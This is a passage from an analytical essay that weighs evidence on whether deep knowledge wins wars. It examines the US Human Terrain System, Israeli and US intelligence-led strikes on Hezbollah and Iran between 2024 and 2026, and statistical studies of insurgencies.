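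A Newsweek reporter visited a team in Maiwand, west of Kandahar, in March 2009. One member, who spoke some Pashto, went out with soldiers for half a day two or three times a week. He told the reporter he didn't really live in Afghanistan, because he lived on an American base and the interpreters he spent time with all came from Kabul. Pacific Standard's *Social Scientists Under Fire* describes a typical outing with another unit as a long walk through a quiet village, with a few conversations, a lot of notes and some photographs. Back on the base, team members wrote up what they had found and questioned other patrols.

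Much of what they provided was basic, such as village profiles and advice to soldiers about Afghan manners, but some of it was better. In Khost, the team AF1 noticed that the Haqqani network, an insurgent group, was gaining strength in one community with unusually many widows. The widows depended on their sons, who could find little paid work except fighting. On the team's advice, the soldiers started job training for the widows.

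*The Truth About Human Terrain Teams* (Davies, 2013) gives two more examples. One team member traced the network of irrigation workers on whom a district's economy depended, and persuaded the local unit to stop interfering with them. Another found that buying supplies for an American base had pushed up prices so much that people thought the soldiers were trying to starve them. Commanders changed their procedures in both cases. These are about the clearest examples of sociocultural knowledge changing what an army did.

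### Size and cost

By late 2008 the Human Terrain System had about 150 people on its teams, which later numbered 31. The last team left Iraq in 2011. The programme closed on 30 September 2014, leaving a small research office in the United States. The Army said commanders in Afghanistan no longer needed the teams once the US combat mission was ending.

The published totals for its cost differ:

| Source | Amount | Period |
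| --- | --- | --- |
| ASIS International's *Anthropology and the Army* (2010) | At least $130 million | Up to early 2010 |
| Vanden Brook, in *Army Kills Controversial Social Science Program* | At least $726 million | 2007 to 2014 |
| Green (2015), in *Turnaround* | Almost $800 million | From its creation to 2014 |
| Price | As much as $800 million | Seven years |

The last three figures are compatible. Vanden Brook, a USA Today reporter, gives a minimum for a period that excludes the first funding, from 2006. Green and Price seem to have rounded up. The ASIS figure is probably much too low even for its date, because Green, a former personnel manager in the programme, writes that its annual cost passed $100 million within about a year of its start. Sims gives a budget of $135 million for 2012 alone. A total between $730 million and $800 million fits this evidence best.

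The Human Terrain System was expensive for a research project, but it was a very small part of US war spending. The Congressional Research Service estimated in December 2014 that the United States had spent about $1.6 trillion on Iraq, Afghanistan and related operations since 2001. The programme accounted for about five cents of every $100 of that spending.

### The 60% claim

The programme grew so fast partly because Colonel Martin Schweitzer, who commanded AF1's brigade, was enthusiastic about it. In October 2007 the New York Times reported that he credited the team with cutting his combat operations by 60%. Newsweek gives his figure as 60% to 70%, and reports that only 19 of 86 districts supported the Afghan government when he arrived and that, by his estimate, 72 did when he left. Schweitzer (2008) also praised the team in testimony to Congress in April 2008.

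The 60% figure was Schweitzer's own assessment, and nobody seems to have published the counts behind it. His baseline is also unclear. He testified on 24 April 2008 that he had come home ten days earlier from a 15-month deployment, so he must have arrived around mid-January 2007. AF1 joined him on 7 February. His brigade had therefore spent less than a month without the team, in midwinter, when fighting in Afghanistan usually slows. He was presumably comparing his year with the previous brigade's, or with what he thought would have happened without the team. The previous brigade had a different commander and different plans, so AF1 was only one of many differences between the two.

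A commander also partly chooses how many combat operations to carry out. If AF1 convinced Schweitzer that talking to elders worked better than raiding houses, he would have ordered fewer raids, whether or not the insurgents were getting weaker. The figure is decent evidence that he took the team's advice, but weak evidence that it was right.

*Message to HTS Anthropologists* (2008), a blog post responding to Schweitzer's account, complained that he had barely defined the "kinetic operations" he was counting, and asked for an experimental control. If combat operations fell from 100 a month to 40 in a province with a team, and from 100 to 50 in a similar province without one, most of the drop would have happened anyway, and the team could take credit for only 10 of the 60 fewer operations.

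The Army had a good opportunity to make such a comparison in 2007, when it had far fewer teams than brigades that wanted one. It could have chosen at random which brigades got a team first, then compared attacks, casualties and tips from local people between those brigades and the ones still waiting. Instead, it sent the teams wherever commanders seemed to need them most.

### The evaluations

One of the first studies also came closest to a controlled comparison. In 2008, Cindy Jebb, Laurel Hummel and Tania Chacho, of the US military academy at West Point, went to Iraq for the Army command that ran the programme and interviewed commanders who had teams and, for comparison, some who had none. They found that commanders and their staffs valued the teams' different point of view, and that some team members had earned enough trust to become special advisers. But the study relied on commanders'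 own accounts, and those without a team could say whether they wanted one but not how many attacks it would have prevented.

In 2009 the House Armed Services Committee noted that the evidence for the programme's benefits was anecdotal. It ordered an independent assessment by March 2010, according to Small Wars Journal's *HASC Assessment Of The Human Terrain System* (2009). The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) completed the assessment in November 2010. Its researchers interviewed commanders, most of whom valued their teams, and reviewed team members' qualifications. Very few members had degrees in anthropology or regional studies, and the researchers doubted that the Defense Department had enough suitable people of its own to fill the posts. The researchers had little time, and the Army command in charge gave them only minimal cooperation.

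In 2011 the Institute for Defense Analyses interviewed 19 commanders, the largest sample in any of these studies. Most also valued their teams.

Christopher Lamb and three colleagues at the National Defense University, one of them Davies, published the most thorough study in 2013. They interviewed nine commanders and former team members, and combined the results with those of the three earlier studies. They focused on the teams in Afghanistan in the programme's early years, and worked without the programme's cooperation. A large majority of commanders again called their teams effective, but Lamb and his colleagues wrote that the teams "collectively were unable to make a major contribution to the counterinsurgency effort".

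Vanden Brook used that sentence as evidence that the programme had failed. Davies (2016), in *Institutional Failure*, replied that it came from a discussion of the Army and the Defense Department as a whole, and that Vanden Brook could cite only one brigade commander who had called his team worthless. Davies seems to be right that most commanders liked their teams. But the sentence is compatible with that, because a team could be useful to its brigade even if all the teams together made little difference to the war.

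Sims held more than 20 interviews, including nine with social scientists who had served on teams, but left out commanders because others had already asked them. He also talked to someone on the civilian side of the US government who knew the teams' work, to find out why the State Department and the aid agency USAID had never created their own. He mainly wanted to know why the Army had sent social scientists to war, and he traces the answer to the crisis over roadside bombs. His book is therefore much better evidence about working conditions than about results. He concludes that how good any team's research could be in a war zone is "open to interpretation".

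A commission appointed by the American Anthropological Association had raised concerns about those conditions in 2009, after reviewing documents and talking to people involved in the programme. It did not try to measure military results. The commission objected that military missions determined the research, that no outside body reviewed it, and that people living under an army might not feel free to refuse to answer. It concluded that such work could not count as legitimate professional anthropology. Davies dismisses the report as biased, and some of the association's members did oppose the wars. But coercion can make research inaccurate as well as unethical, because people who are afraid of a patrol may say whatever will make it leave.

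### What satisfied commanders can tell us

Price notes that four studies based on interviews all found that commanders valued the programme. The studies overlap, since the last reused the others' results, but they are still good evidence of whether commanders used what the teams told them. A brigade commander knows whether a team told him something new and whether he changed an order because of it. Knowledge leads to success only if, among other conditions, the people who decide act on it, and these commanders did so at least some of the time.

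A commander is a much poorer judge of what would have happened without the team, because he cannot repeat his year in command without it. Davies reports that many commanders wanted a team with every company, but they gave up nothing to get one, and few people refuse help on those terms. Asking how many soldiers they would have given up for a team would have revealed more. Sims adds that Petraeus and the defence secretary, Robert Gates, both supported the programme, which may have made officers reluctant to criticise it.

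Commanders may also have been unable to tell good cultural advice from bad. They judged the teams less harshly than the teams' own members did. In Maiwand, soldiers and officers often described the team to Newsweek's reporter as cultural experts. One of these experts, a former Marine with five months of training for the job, didn't know that the Hazaras were one of Afghanistan's main ethnic groups. (He wrote a year later that he had learned a great deal.)

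Green's account gives another reason to doubt that commanders' satisfaction is good evidence of the teams' quality. He writes that team members in 2008 often lacked basic skills, and that some were considered fit only for washing vehicles, but that they were much more capable by 2014. Yet commanders were mostly pleased with their teams in the early studies, and so were almost all of those who answered an internal survey in 2014. If Green is right about the change in quality, satisfaction stayed high whether the teams were good or bad.

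### Why the teams did not change the wars

The simplest explanation is that many of the teams weren't very good. In the rush to go from five teams to 26, the programme hired some people without interviewing them. The salaries, which Green puts at $250,000 to $400,000 a year, attracted some well-qualified people and many who mostly wanted the money. Investigators later looked into padded timesheets and sexual harassment. When the programme moved its staff from contractor to government jobs in 2009, over a third of those deployed quit.

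Better management could have solved only part of this. Sims points out that the Army wanted people who knew a particular part of Iraq or Afghanistan, spoke the language, had long experience of fieldwork and were fit enough to go on patrol. Hardly anyone in American universities fit that description, and many anthropologists refused any involvement in the programme. Davies replies that expertise wasn't always necessary, since neither of the people who made the discoveries about irrigation and prices was an expert on Afghanistan. His examples show that a careful newcomer could learn useful things quickly, but not how often newcomers got things wrong.

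Many teams also spent their time on the wrong work. They were supposed to answer the brigade's harder questions, but often ended up taking a census of each village, which ordinary soldiers could have done. One commander told Lamb and his colleagues that this was like "using a squirt gun to fight a forest fire".

Short tours made it hard to build on what anyone learned. The teams were meant to solve this by staying when a brigade went home, and Price thinks they did provide some continuity. But their own members came and went constantly, and Davies writes that a very good team could shrink to a single person.

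Connable (2009), a Marine officer who had run the Marine Corps' cultural intelligence programme, thought the whole approach was a mistake. The US military already had officers whose job was to understand foreign societies, but too few of them. In 2003 the active Marine Corps had fewer than 20 specialists on the Middle East, and about half of them were too senior to serve with a unit or held posts they couldn't deploy from. Connable wanted to train more of these officers and to teach culture to ordinary staffs. He argued that the Human Terrain System drew money or attention away from nearly every other cultural programme in the military.

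Connable supported this with the example of Anbar, in western Iraq. From 2004, Marines and soldiers there held meetings with tribal leaders, polled residents and directed contracts to meet local needs, all before the first Human Terrain Team existed. He credited these efforts with helping the Awakening, the movement in which Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda. By September 2008, violence in Anbar had fallen to very low levels.

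Anbar is serious evidence that sociocultural knowledge is valuable. The Americans needed to know which leaders mattered and what they wanted before they could work with them, much as Cortés needed to know who hated the Mexica. But as in Mexico, the allies had their own reasons to fight. Al-Qaeda had been killing sheikhs and taking over their businesses, and the tribes needed American firepower and money to fight back. The success also didn't last. The Iraqi government never gave the Sunni tribes the place they had hoped for, and in 2014 the Islamic State took over much of the province. The Americans had understood the tribes well enough to make a deal with them, but couldn't make the Iraqi government keep it after US forces left.

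Connable's claim that the Human Terrain System took money from better programmes is harder to assess. If it had, we would expect those programmes to have done well once it closed. Davies saw no sign of this in 2016, when the Army was shrinking or closing many of the units it had set up to learn from these wars. This is some evidence against Connable's claim, but budgets were falling in general, and by then the Army had lost interest in counterinsurgency. *Lost in Translation* (Sansom, 2014), an Army officer's thesis, finds that the Army typically begins a war knowing too little about the society, builds something at great expense to fill the gap, and abandons it afterwards.

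Green replies that the critics were describing the programme as it was in 2009. In 2010 the Army replaced the leadership and introduced proper rules on hiring, pay and discipline. The training dropout rate fell by 61% between 2009 and 2013. A team leader's average pay fell from about $400,000 in 2008 to about $200,000 in 2014, with no evidence that this made the teams worse. Green helped run the personnel side, so he isn't neutral, but Army auditors also found the programme in good order in 2014.

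Green describes a turnaround in management, but he admits that there are no verifiable performance measures from 2008 to compare with later results. The turnaround also came late, because the United States began withdrawing troops from Afghanistan in 2011. The improvement still makes it harder to blame everything on bad hiring, since by Green's account the teams were at their best in years when the war was going no better.

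The sociologist Paul Joseph, who interviewed team members for a 2014 book, concluded that the concept failed because it never altered the war's strategy. Price objects that no such programme could have rescued a flawed strategy, and that the teams were productive at the tactical level. The two seem to agree about the facts. The teams advised brigades, whose commanders couldn't decide how long the United States would stay, whom it would support in Kabul, or what to do about the Taliban's refuge in Pakistan.

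Even within a single village, understanding local people did not always help soldiers avoid angering them. In the spring of 2011, a team member named Ryan Evans was walking with British soldiers across a wheat field in Helmand to avoid possible bombs on the footpaths. An angry Afghan shouted that the British had told farmers to grow wheat instead of opium poppies, and now they were walking through the wheat. The soldiers needed no cultural expertise to understand his complaint, but they had no safe way around the field.

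Sansom tells a similar story about a platoon that visited the village of Mangritay in 2008 to ask about rocket attacks. An elder said the Taliban were like ants in the wheat, too many to stop. He said he understood that the Americans wanted to help, but that they would leave one day and the Taliban would then kill anyone who had cooperated. The interpreter left out nearly all of this, and the patrol leader went away swearing. A week later, more rockets came from the same place.

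Sansom uses the story to argue for better training in language and culture. A competent interpreter would have helped, since the elder had pointed out the ridge that the fighters probably came from, which was useful for targeting. But even with a perfect understanding of the elder, the patrol leader couldn't have promised that American soldiers would be there in ten years, so the commitment problem would have remained.

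### Other attempts

Several other programmes tried to fill the same gap. In January 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the senior American intelligence officer in Afghanistan, published a paper called "Fixing Intel" with Matt Pottinger and Paul Batchelor. They argued that the intelligence agencies had focused so heavily on finding insurgents that they couldn't answer basic questions about the people the insurgents lived among. Soldiers and aid workers had much of this information in their heads and notebooks, but it didn't reach the analysts who advised senior commanders. "Fixing Intel" proposed that analysts travel from district to district collecting it, as journalists would, and share it through new information centres. The knowledge was scattered, as it had been before Pearl Harbor. Davies cites a soldier's account of one unit that successfully adopted a similar system with the help of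 a Human Terrain Team, but a single participant's account is weak evidence.

The US military started the AfPak Hands programme in 2009 to address the problem of short tours. The programme taught officers Dari, Pashto or Urdu and sent them to the region repeatedly, with related jobs between deployments. Participants complained that they often barely used their training in their posts, and that the programme did little for their careers. Officers who wanted promotion were usually better off commanding a conventional unit.

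Female engagement teams approached Afghan women, whom male soldiers usually couldn't talk to. Special operations forces had their own version, the cultural support teams, whose members took a six-week course and then served for up to a year. As of 2016, Davies knew of no public study of how effective either kind of team was. They may well have learned a lot, since they could reach half of the population that other soldiers couldn't, but there is no good evidence of what difference it made.

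### Was this a test of deep knowledge?

Those who believe that knowledge wins wars can reply that the United States never had much of it. The best support for this is *What We Need to Learn*, which the US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction published in August 2021, the month the Taliban retook Kabul. The report drew on 13 years of audits and hundreds of interviews, and concluded that American officials had rarely understood the country even moderately well. Staff left so often that it described the turnover as "annual lobotomies". Officials had built a formal legal system in a country where people settled 80% to 90% of their disputes informally. They had also empowered local strongmen who preyed on the population, and some projects meant to reduce conflict had made it worse.

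On this reading, the Human Terrain System added too little knowledge, too late, to be much of a test of premise 3, the claim that more knowledge makes victory more likely. It put a handful of people, few of whom knew the country, alongside each brigade of 3,000, and it started more than five years into the war in Afghanistan.

The Americans' ignorance was well documented before their defeat, so we don't have to infer it from the outcome. That inference would be the circular defence, in which people decide after a defeat that the loser can't really have understood the enemy. In 2009 Newsweek's reporter met the expert who hadn't heard of the Hazaras, and in 2010, when it was far from certain that the Taliban would win, Flynn complained about the state of American intelligence. The inspector general's review came out later, so it does less to rule out hindsight.

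The rival reading is right that the programme's failure to turn the war around is weak evidence of what an army with deep knowledge of Afghanistan could have done. It is less convincing as an explanation of the defeat. The inspector general named seven areas of failure, and ignorance of Afghan society was only one. Others included a confused strategy, unrealistic deadlines and projects that the Afghans couldn't afford to maintain. Officials knew about some of these problems for years. For example, they kept setting short deadlines mostly because of politics in Washington, and more cultural expertise would not have changed that.

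By contrast, the American occupation of Japan after 1945 achieved most of its aims, and the results lasted. The US Army studied Japanese opinion through its own social research division, and the Americans kept the emperor on his throne, partly on the advice of people who knew Japan well. This knowledge probably helped a good deal by making the Americans less likely to provoke unnecessary resistance. But Japan had already surrendered and still had a working government to carry out orders, and no armed movement was waiting for the occupiers to leave.

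The Taliban are an even better comparison, because they presumably understood rural Afghanistan far better than any Human Terrain Team did. But that understanding can't by itself explain their victory in 2021, which therefore supports premise 3 less strongly than it seems to. They had much the same understanding in 2001, when American air power and their Afghan enemies drove them from power in about two months. It probably helped them survive as an insurgency for 20 years, but they took Kabul only once the United States had decided to stop fighting.

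## Intelligence dominance over Iran and Hezbollah, 2024 to 2026

The war in Afghanistan was a poor test of deep knowledge. A much better test comes from the campaigns that Israel, later with the United States, has fought against Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party that Iran supports. Israel's intelligence services failed to stop Hamas on 7 October 2023, but they had spent years penetrating Hezbollah and Iran, and could often tell where a particular commander would be at a particular hour. In *Missing Intelligence*, Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill of RUSI, a British defence think tank, credit Israel and the United States with "intelligence dominance" over Iran.

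### Hezbollah in 2024

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded at almost the same moment, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including two children, and injured more than 3,000. Hezbollah had switched to pagers because it knew Israel could track mobile phones. Israel took advantage of this precaution by using front companies to sell Hezbollah pagers with explosives hidden in the batteries.

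Ten days later, Israeli aircraft bombed Hezbollah's underground headquarters in Beirut and killed Hassan Nasrallah, its leader since 1992. Israel had to know both where the bunker was and that Nasrallah was inside it.

Hours before the pagers exploded, Israel's security cabinet made it a war aim to return about 60,000 evacuated people to their homes near the Lebanese border. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire in November 2024 and stayed out of Iran's war with Israel in June 2025. It did join the 2026 war, but *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Ewers and Tabatabai, describes it as much weaker than before. American experts had expected Hezbollah and Iran's other allies to do much of the damage in such a war, but these allies did far less than predicted.

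Israel's campaign against Hezbollah is close to the best recent case for premise 3, the claim that more knowledge makes victory more likely. All four conditions held. Israel knew what it needed to know, its leaders acted, its aircraft could reach the bunker, and Hezbollah had no time to replace its radios or its commanders. But Israel also bombed Lebanon heavily for two months and sent in ground troops, and the fall of Syria's government in December 2024 cut Hezbollah's main supply route, so intelligence explains only part of the success. That success was also incomplete, because by March 2026 Hezbollah was firing at Israel again.

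### The June 2025 war

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear programme and military leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, based on interviews with senior Israeli officials, reports that Israel redirected some missiles in mid-flight because their targets had moved. One of these strikes killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who had just gone from his office to a nearby flat. He ran the missile force of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military organisation.

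The United States joined in on 22 June and bombed three nuclear sites. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. In a leaked preliminary assessment, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated with limited confidence that the strikes had delayed it by months.

Nobody outside Iran has been able to settle the question, because Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses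 Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates the agency's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, to the day the bombing began. The attack badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but it also deprived the attackers of one of their best sources of information about what was left.

### How Israel found Khamenei

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, and an Israeli air strike killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989. The Financial Times reported, in an article The Irish Times ran as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier. One camera had a view of the street near Khamenei's compound. According to CTech's *Hacked Tehran traffic cameras fed Israeli intelligence before strike on Khamenei*, analysts used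 it to learn where his guards parked, when they came to work and whom they escorted. The Defense Post adds that Israel used software to sort through billions of data points and identify who was connected to whom and who made decisions.

The cameras were only one source. Just Security's *How Good is Our Intelligence on Iran?* mentions a human source, recruited by the Americans, who could describe Khamenei's daily routine. Israel had also broken into payment systems and the Guards' own databases, some of which listed where leaders would shelter in a crisis. Iran had made this easier by sending its internet traffic through a few central hubs so that the government could shut it off during protests. Anyone who got into a hub could read the messages of guards, advisers and relatives. When Iran banned guards from using phones at work, Israel lost some information for a while, but the guards still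 checked their phones after their shifts.

Israeli officials told the Inquirer that they had followed the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the previous year. The war plan already included an attack on one of these meetings. When Israel learned that the meeting on 28 February had moved from the evening to the morning, it brought the attack forward. Ynetnews' *'We knew Tehran like Jerusalem'* reports that Israel also jammed mobile phone antennas. The strike killed Khamenei, the defence minister, the head of the armed forces and the commander of the Guards.

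Most of this comes from anonymous officials, who have good reasons to exaggerate what their services know. Some of it has separate support. Two people told the Associated Press that hacked cameras were used to plan the attack, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. But Israel also made mistakes. In early March it bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to be choosing Khamenei's successor, but they were meeting online. An Israeli official said afterwards that the aim had only been to stop the meeting. Iran's leaders also made the attack easier by meeting above ground in central Tehran while a huge American force was nearby. One Israeli official told the Inquirer that nobody could explain why they did.

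### Thirteen thousand targets

The United States relied on the Maven Smart System, AI-supported software that runs on Palantir technology. It combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets to officers. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. These counts come from the attackers and cover targets hit, which may not all have been destroyed.

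Strikes on the first day hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Ewers and Tabatabai put it at 170. American officials have told reporters that the United States was involved. According to press reports, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI led to the strike. The Pentagon has not released its findings.

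By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking ships and American bases. A shortage of known targets was therefore probably no longer what limited the campaign, and software that found more of them would have helped little. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

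### What the attackers wanted and what they got

Trump's aims at the start included bringing down the regime. On 2 March he gave a shorter list, which The Intercept (2026) quotes: destroy Iran's missiles and navy, make sure it can never get a nuclear weapon, and stop it from arming groups abroad. Israel shared most of these aims and was more committed to regime change.

The heaviest fighting lasted a little over five weeks, until a ceasefire in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding to end the war, but it did not hold, and Trump declared the ceasefire over in July (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks in late November as stalled, with both sides still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring.

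The regime survived. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, whom the first strike had badly injured, succeeded him, and the Guards now hold more power. The attackers wanted a government that would behave differently, but by most accounts the new one is more hardline, although Trump has argued that the change of leaders counts as regime change.

Estimates of the setback to Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. The Israeli military analyst Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, puts the delay at three to five years, based on conversations with Israeli experts. Daily Dispatch's *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026), a Reuters review, calls the programme largely intact. Both say Iran probably still has its enriched uranium.

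Before the war, Iran had between 2,500 and 6,000 ballistic missiles. A month into the war, American sources told Reuters that the strikes had destroyed a third of the arsenal and probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third (The Daily Observer, 2026). Leaked American assessments later found that Iran had restored 30 of 33 missile sites. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) warns that there is no reliable public estimate of the remaining stock. In July, Iran could still hit an American base in Jordan.

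Before the war, the Strait of Hormuz was open and carried about a fifth of the world's oil, so nobody had to list an open strait as an aim. After the war began, Iran closed it to its enemies and their friends, charged some other ships a toll and let its own oil through. The price of oil rose above $100 a barrel, and the United States then blockaded Iran's ports.

On 4 December 2026 a senior Iranian official said Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The US military said it had redirected 163 vessels under the blockade and had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait in recent months. These figures are hard to reconcile with O'Connor's description, a week earlier, of a few tankers braving a strait that was effectively closed. Iran claims almost daily that tankers are hitting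 its mines, but the United States says there are no mines. Independent monitors have struggled to verify the Iranian claims, although International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Iranian attacks have disabled some vessels.

### The plan to replace the regime

Israel had a three-part plan for what would follow Khamenei's death, which Eyal (2026) describes in *Kurds, Ahmadinejad and a march on Tehran*. Kurdish fighters would invade, crowds would fill the streets, and Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a former president known for denying the Holocaust, would take over as Israel's chosen leader. On the eve of the war, the Mossad told Israel's security cabinet that regime change would come within "one to three years", but one minister told Eyal that the ministers had understood it would be rapid.

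The United States halted the central operation, so we can't know what the whole plan would have achieved, but part of it was tested. Israel killed Iran's leaders and kept killing their replacements, more than 250 senior officials by its own count, but mass protests did not follow. Iranians had protested in huge numbers in December and January, until the government brutally suppressed them. Once the bombing started, many stayed at home because they feared the bombs and the police. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes an analyst who thought the attacks had increased nationalism and unity. In Ynetnews' *The Iran war*, Raz Zimmt, who directs Iran research at an Israeli think tank, adds that talk of Kurdish separatism made people fear the country would break up.

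The same services that could follow a bodyguard home thus had a poor idea of how Iranian society would respond. This is less odd than it sounds. A guard's routine already exists, and a camera can record it. Whether millions of people would march during a bombing campaign was something they hadn't yet decided, and the attack itself changed their reasons. Just Security calls killing leaders far less complex than starting an uprising. (Statistical studies of such killings tell us more about how often they break an organisation.)

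### Venezuela as a model

Trump had recently seen a plan of this kind go well. On 3 January 2026, American forces used their detailed knowledge of Nicolás Maduro's habits to seize him in Caracas within hours. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and dealt with Washington. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* quotes a December post in which Trump wrote, "We won the war in Venezuela in one day." That claim is reasonable if the aim was to remove Maduro and get a more cooperative government. The operation is good evidence that targeting knowledge can produce a quick political result when the successors are willing to make a deal.

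Zimmt and RUSI both argue that this success raised Trump's hopes for Iran. Ewers and Tabatabai suggest two other precedents: Iran responded mildly after the United States killed General Qasem Soleimani in 2020, and again after the bombing of June 2025. Anyone relying on these cases would have expected another mild response in 2026, but this time Iran's leaders were fighting for the regime's survival. Chatham House argues that Iran's earlier restraint was deliberate, and that Iran used those confrontations to study American and Israeli missile defences. That may give Iran too much credit in hindsight. Either way, Iran's record contained little evidence of how it would respond to a threat to the regime's survival.

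### Did Washington know?

Lomas and Savill argue that American intelligence was mostly right but the president didn't use it. According to the leaks they cite, the CIA judged a few weeks before the war that hardliners from the Guards might replace Khamenei. American officials thought the Israeli plan for regime change was "detached from reality", and the CIA's director called it "farcical". The military had also for decades regarded the closure of the strait as a major risk. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) cites two officials who said the administration could probably have prevented the closure by stationing ships there from the start.

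Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said of the strait's closure, "We planned for it." Lomas and Savill accept that the administration had considered the risk but, based on press reports, think its leaders then played it down. A government that expected a strong response would probably have sent more air defences to the Gulf states, and one that expected trouble in the strait might have attacked the Guards' small boats before Iran's larger warships.

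Just Security suggests there may have been a gap in the intelligence itself. It praises the tracking of Khamenei but finds no sign that either country knew in advance what Iran planned to do. Its main evidence is that both governments seemed surprised. This is weak evidence because, as Just Security acknowledges, they would have been just as surprised if they had ignored warnings from their agencies. The leaked warnings make that explanation more likely, although they come from officials with an obvious interest in saying they had been right.

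Ewers and Tabatabai support a mixture of the two. They say that planners had spent decades testing scenarios that included much of what happened, and they confirm that experts expected the regime to survive the loss of its leaders. But the experts wrongly thought Iran would spare neutral neighbours such as Oman, and it attacked all six Gulf Arab states on the first day. They also thought Iran would close the strait only as a last resort, because a closure would stop its own exports, and didn't foresee that it would block some ships and let others through. So the agencies seem to have known enough to advise against the war, or at least to prepare for it better, but not enough to predict how Iran would fight.

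Excellent targeting knowledge may even have made the decision worse. Israel's defence minister later said that Israel had planned to attack in the summer of 2026. Ben-Yishai writes that Israeli military intelligence unexpectedly found a chance in February to kill Khamenei and the security leadership within minutes, and that this was part of the reason for the haste. Because information about a person's location can go out of date within hours, the leaders were under pressure to decide quickly, but the questions of who would replace Khamenei and who would protect the tankers needed months of work.

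### Means and adaptation

Better forecasts would not have solved every problem. To remove or destroy the enriched uranium, the attackers would probably have had to send soldiers into deep, fortified tunnels. Zimmt writes that they had a plan for this and shelved it, probably because leaders feared that many soldiers would be killed, wounded or captured. They shelved plans for the strait for similar reasons. In both cases, the attackers had a good idea of what they needed to do but lacked a way to do it with losses they would accept.

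Iran had also prepared for this kind of attack. Since 2005 the Guards had been developing a "mosaic defence", in which local commanders can keep fighting without orders from above. Iran's foreign minister said the country had spent two decades studying American defeats in wars in neighbouring countries. Iran was very slow to adapt in some respects, as the meeting on 28 February shows, but its leaders had planned for their own deaths to matter less, which lowered the value of knowing where they were. Many analysts had read about the doctrine before the attack, and the attackers could have done so too.

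Knowing exactly what Iran wanted would still have left a commitment problem like those in Fearon's theory of war. According to Zimmt, Iran's leaders believed that giving up the nuclear programme and control of the strait would leave them too weak to stop the United States and Israel from attacking again. Washington could hardly persuade them otherwise, because the February attack had surprised them during talks on the nuclear programme. The surprise helped the first strike and presumably made every later promise less believable.

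### The case for the attackers

Iran has suffered heavy losses. Washington Examiner's *Iran’s leadership emerges from war battered and transformed* (2026) cites an Israeli estimate from mid-March of 6,000 dead Iranian soldiers and security personnel, and a count of at least 6,620 by Hengaw, a human rights group in Norway. By June, Iranian fire had killed seven American and nine Israeli soldiers. Iran lost air defences, factories and bases that it had built over decades, and the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An analyst told the Examiner that Iran considers itself the winner only because it defined victory as survival.

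Shuker and Milburn wrote in July that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". That claim now looks premature. Iran has demanded an end to sanctions and the blockade, but in early December it had neither. Its regime has survived, and it has gained a new means of pressure in the strait, but it is poorer and more isolated from its allies than it was in 2023. Neither side has achieved strategic success so far.

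In The Algemeiner's *Was Israel’s War With Iran a Success?* (2026), Eado Hecht and Eitan Shamir argue that it is too early to judge, because a war's political effects can take years to appear. They are right that the verdict could change. A poorer Iran with quarrelling leaders might collapse, and people might then trace the collapse to the strike on Khamenei. But we can still judge the planners by their forecasts. Many expected a quick collapse and were wrong, though the Mossad's estimate of "one to three years" does not run out until early 2029.

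## Statistical studies of insurgencies and of the killing of leaders

Israel's killings of Hassan Nasrallah and Ali Khamenei were extremely well-informed attacks, but two cases are too few to show what such attacks usually achieve. Political scientists have tried to find out by collecting as many conflicts of one kind as they can, including little-known ones, and comparing the outcomes. Most of this work is about insurgencies. Insurgents hide among civilians, so a government can be far stronger than they are and still not know whom to fight. Insurgencies are therefore the wars in which lack of knowledge is most likely to be the main obstacle to success.

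### Why governments began to lose

Governments have defeated insurgencies much less often since the First World War than before it. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) studied 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. Great powers defeated about 81% of the insurgencies they fought before the war and 40% afterwards. For other states, the share fell from 80% to 33%.

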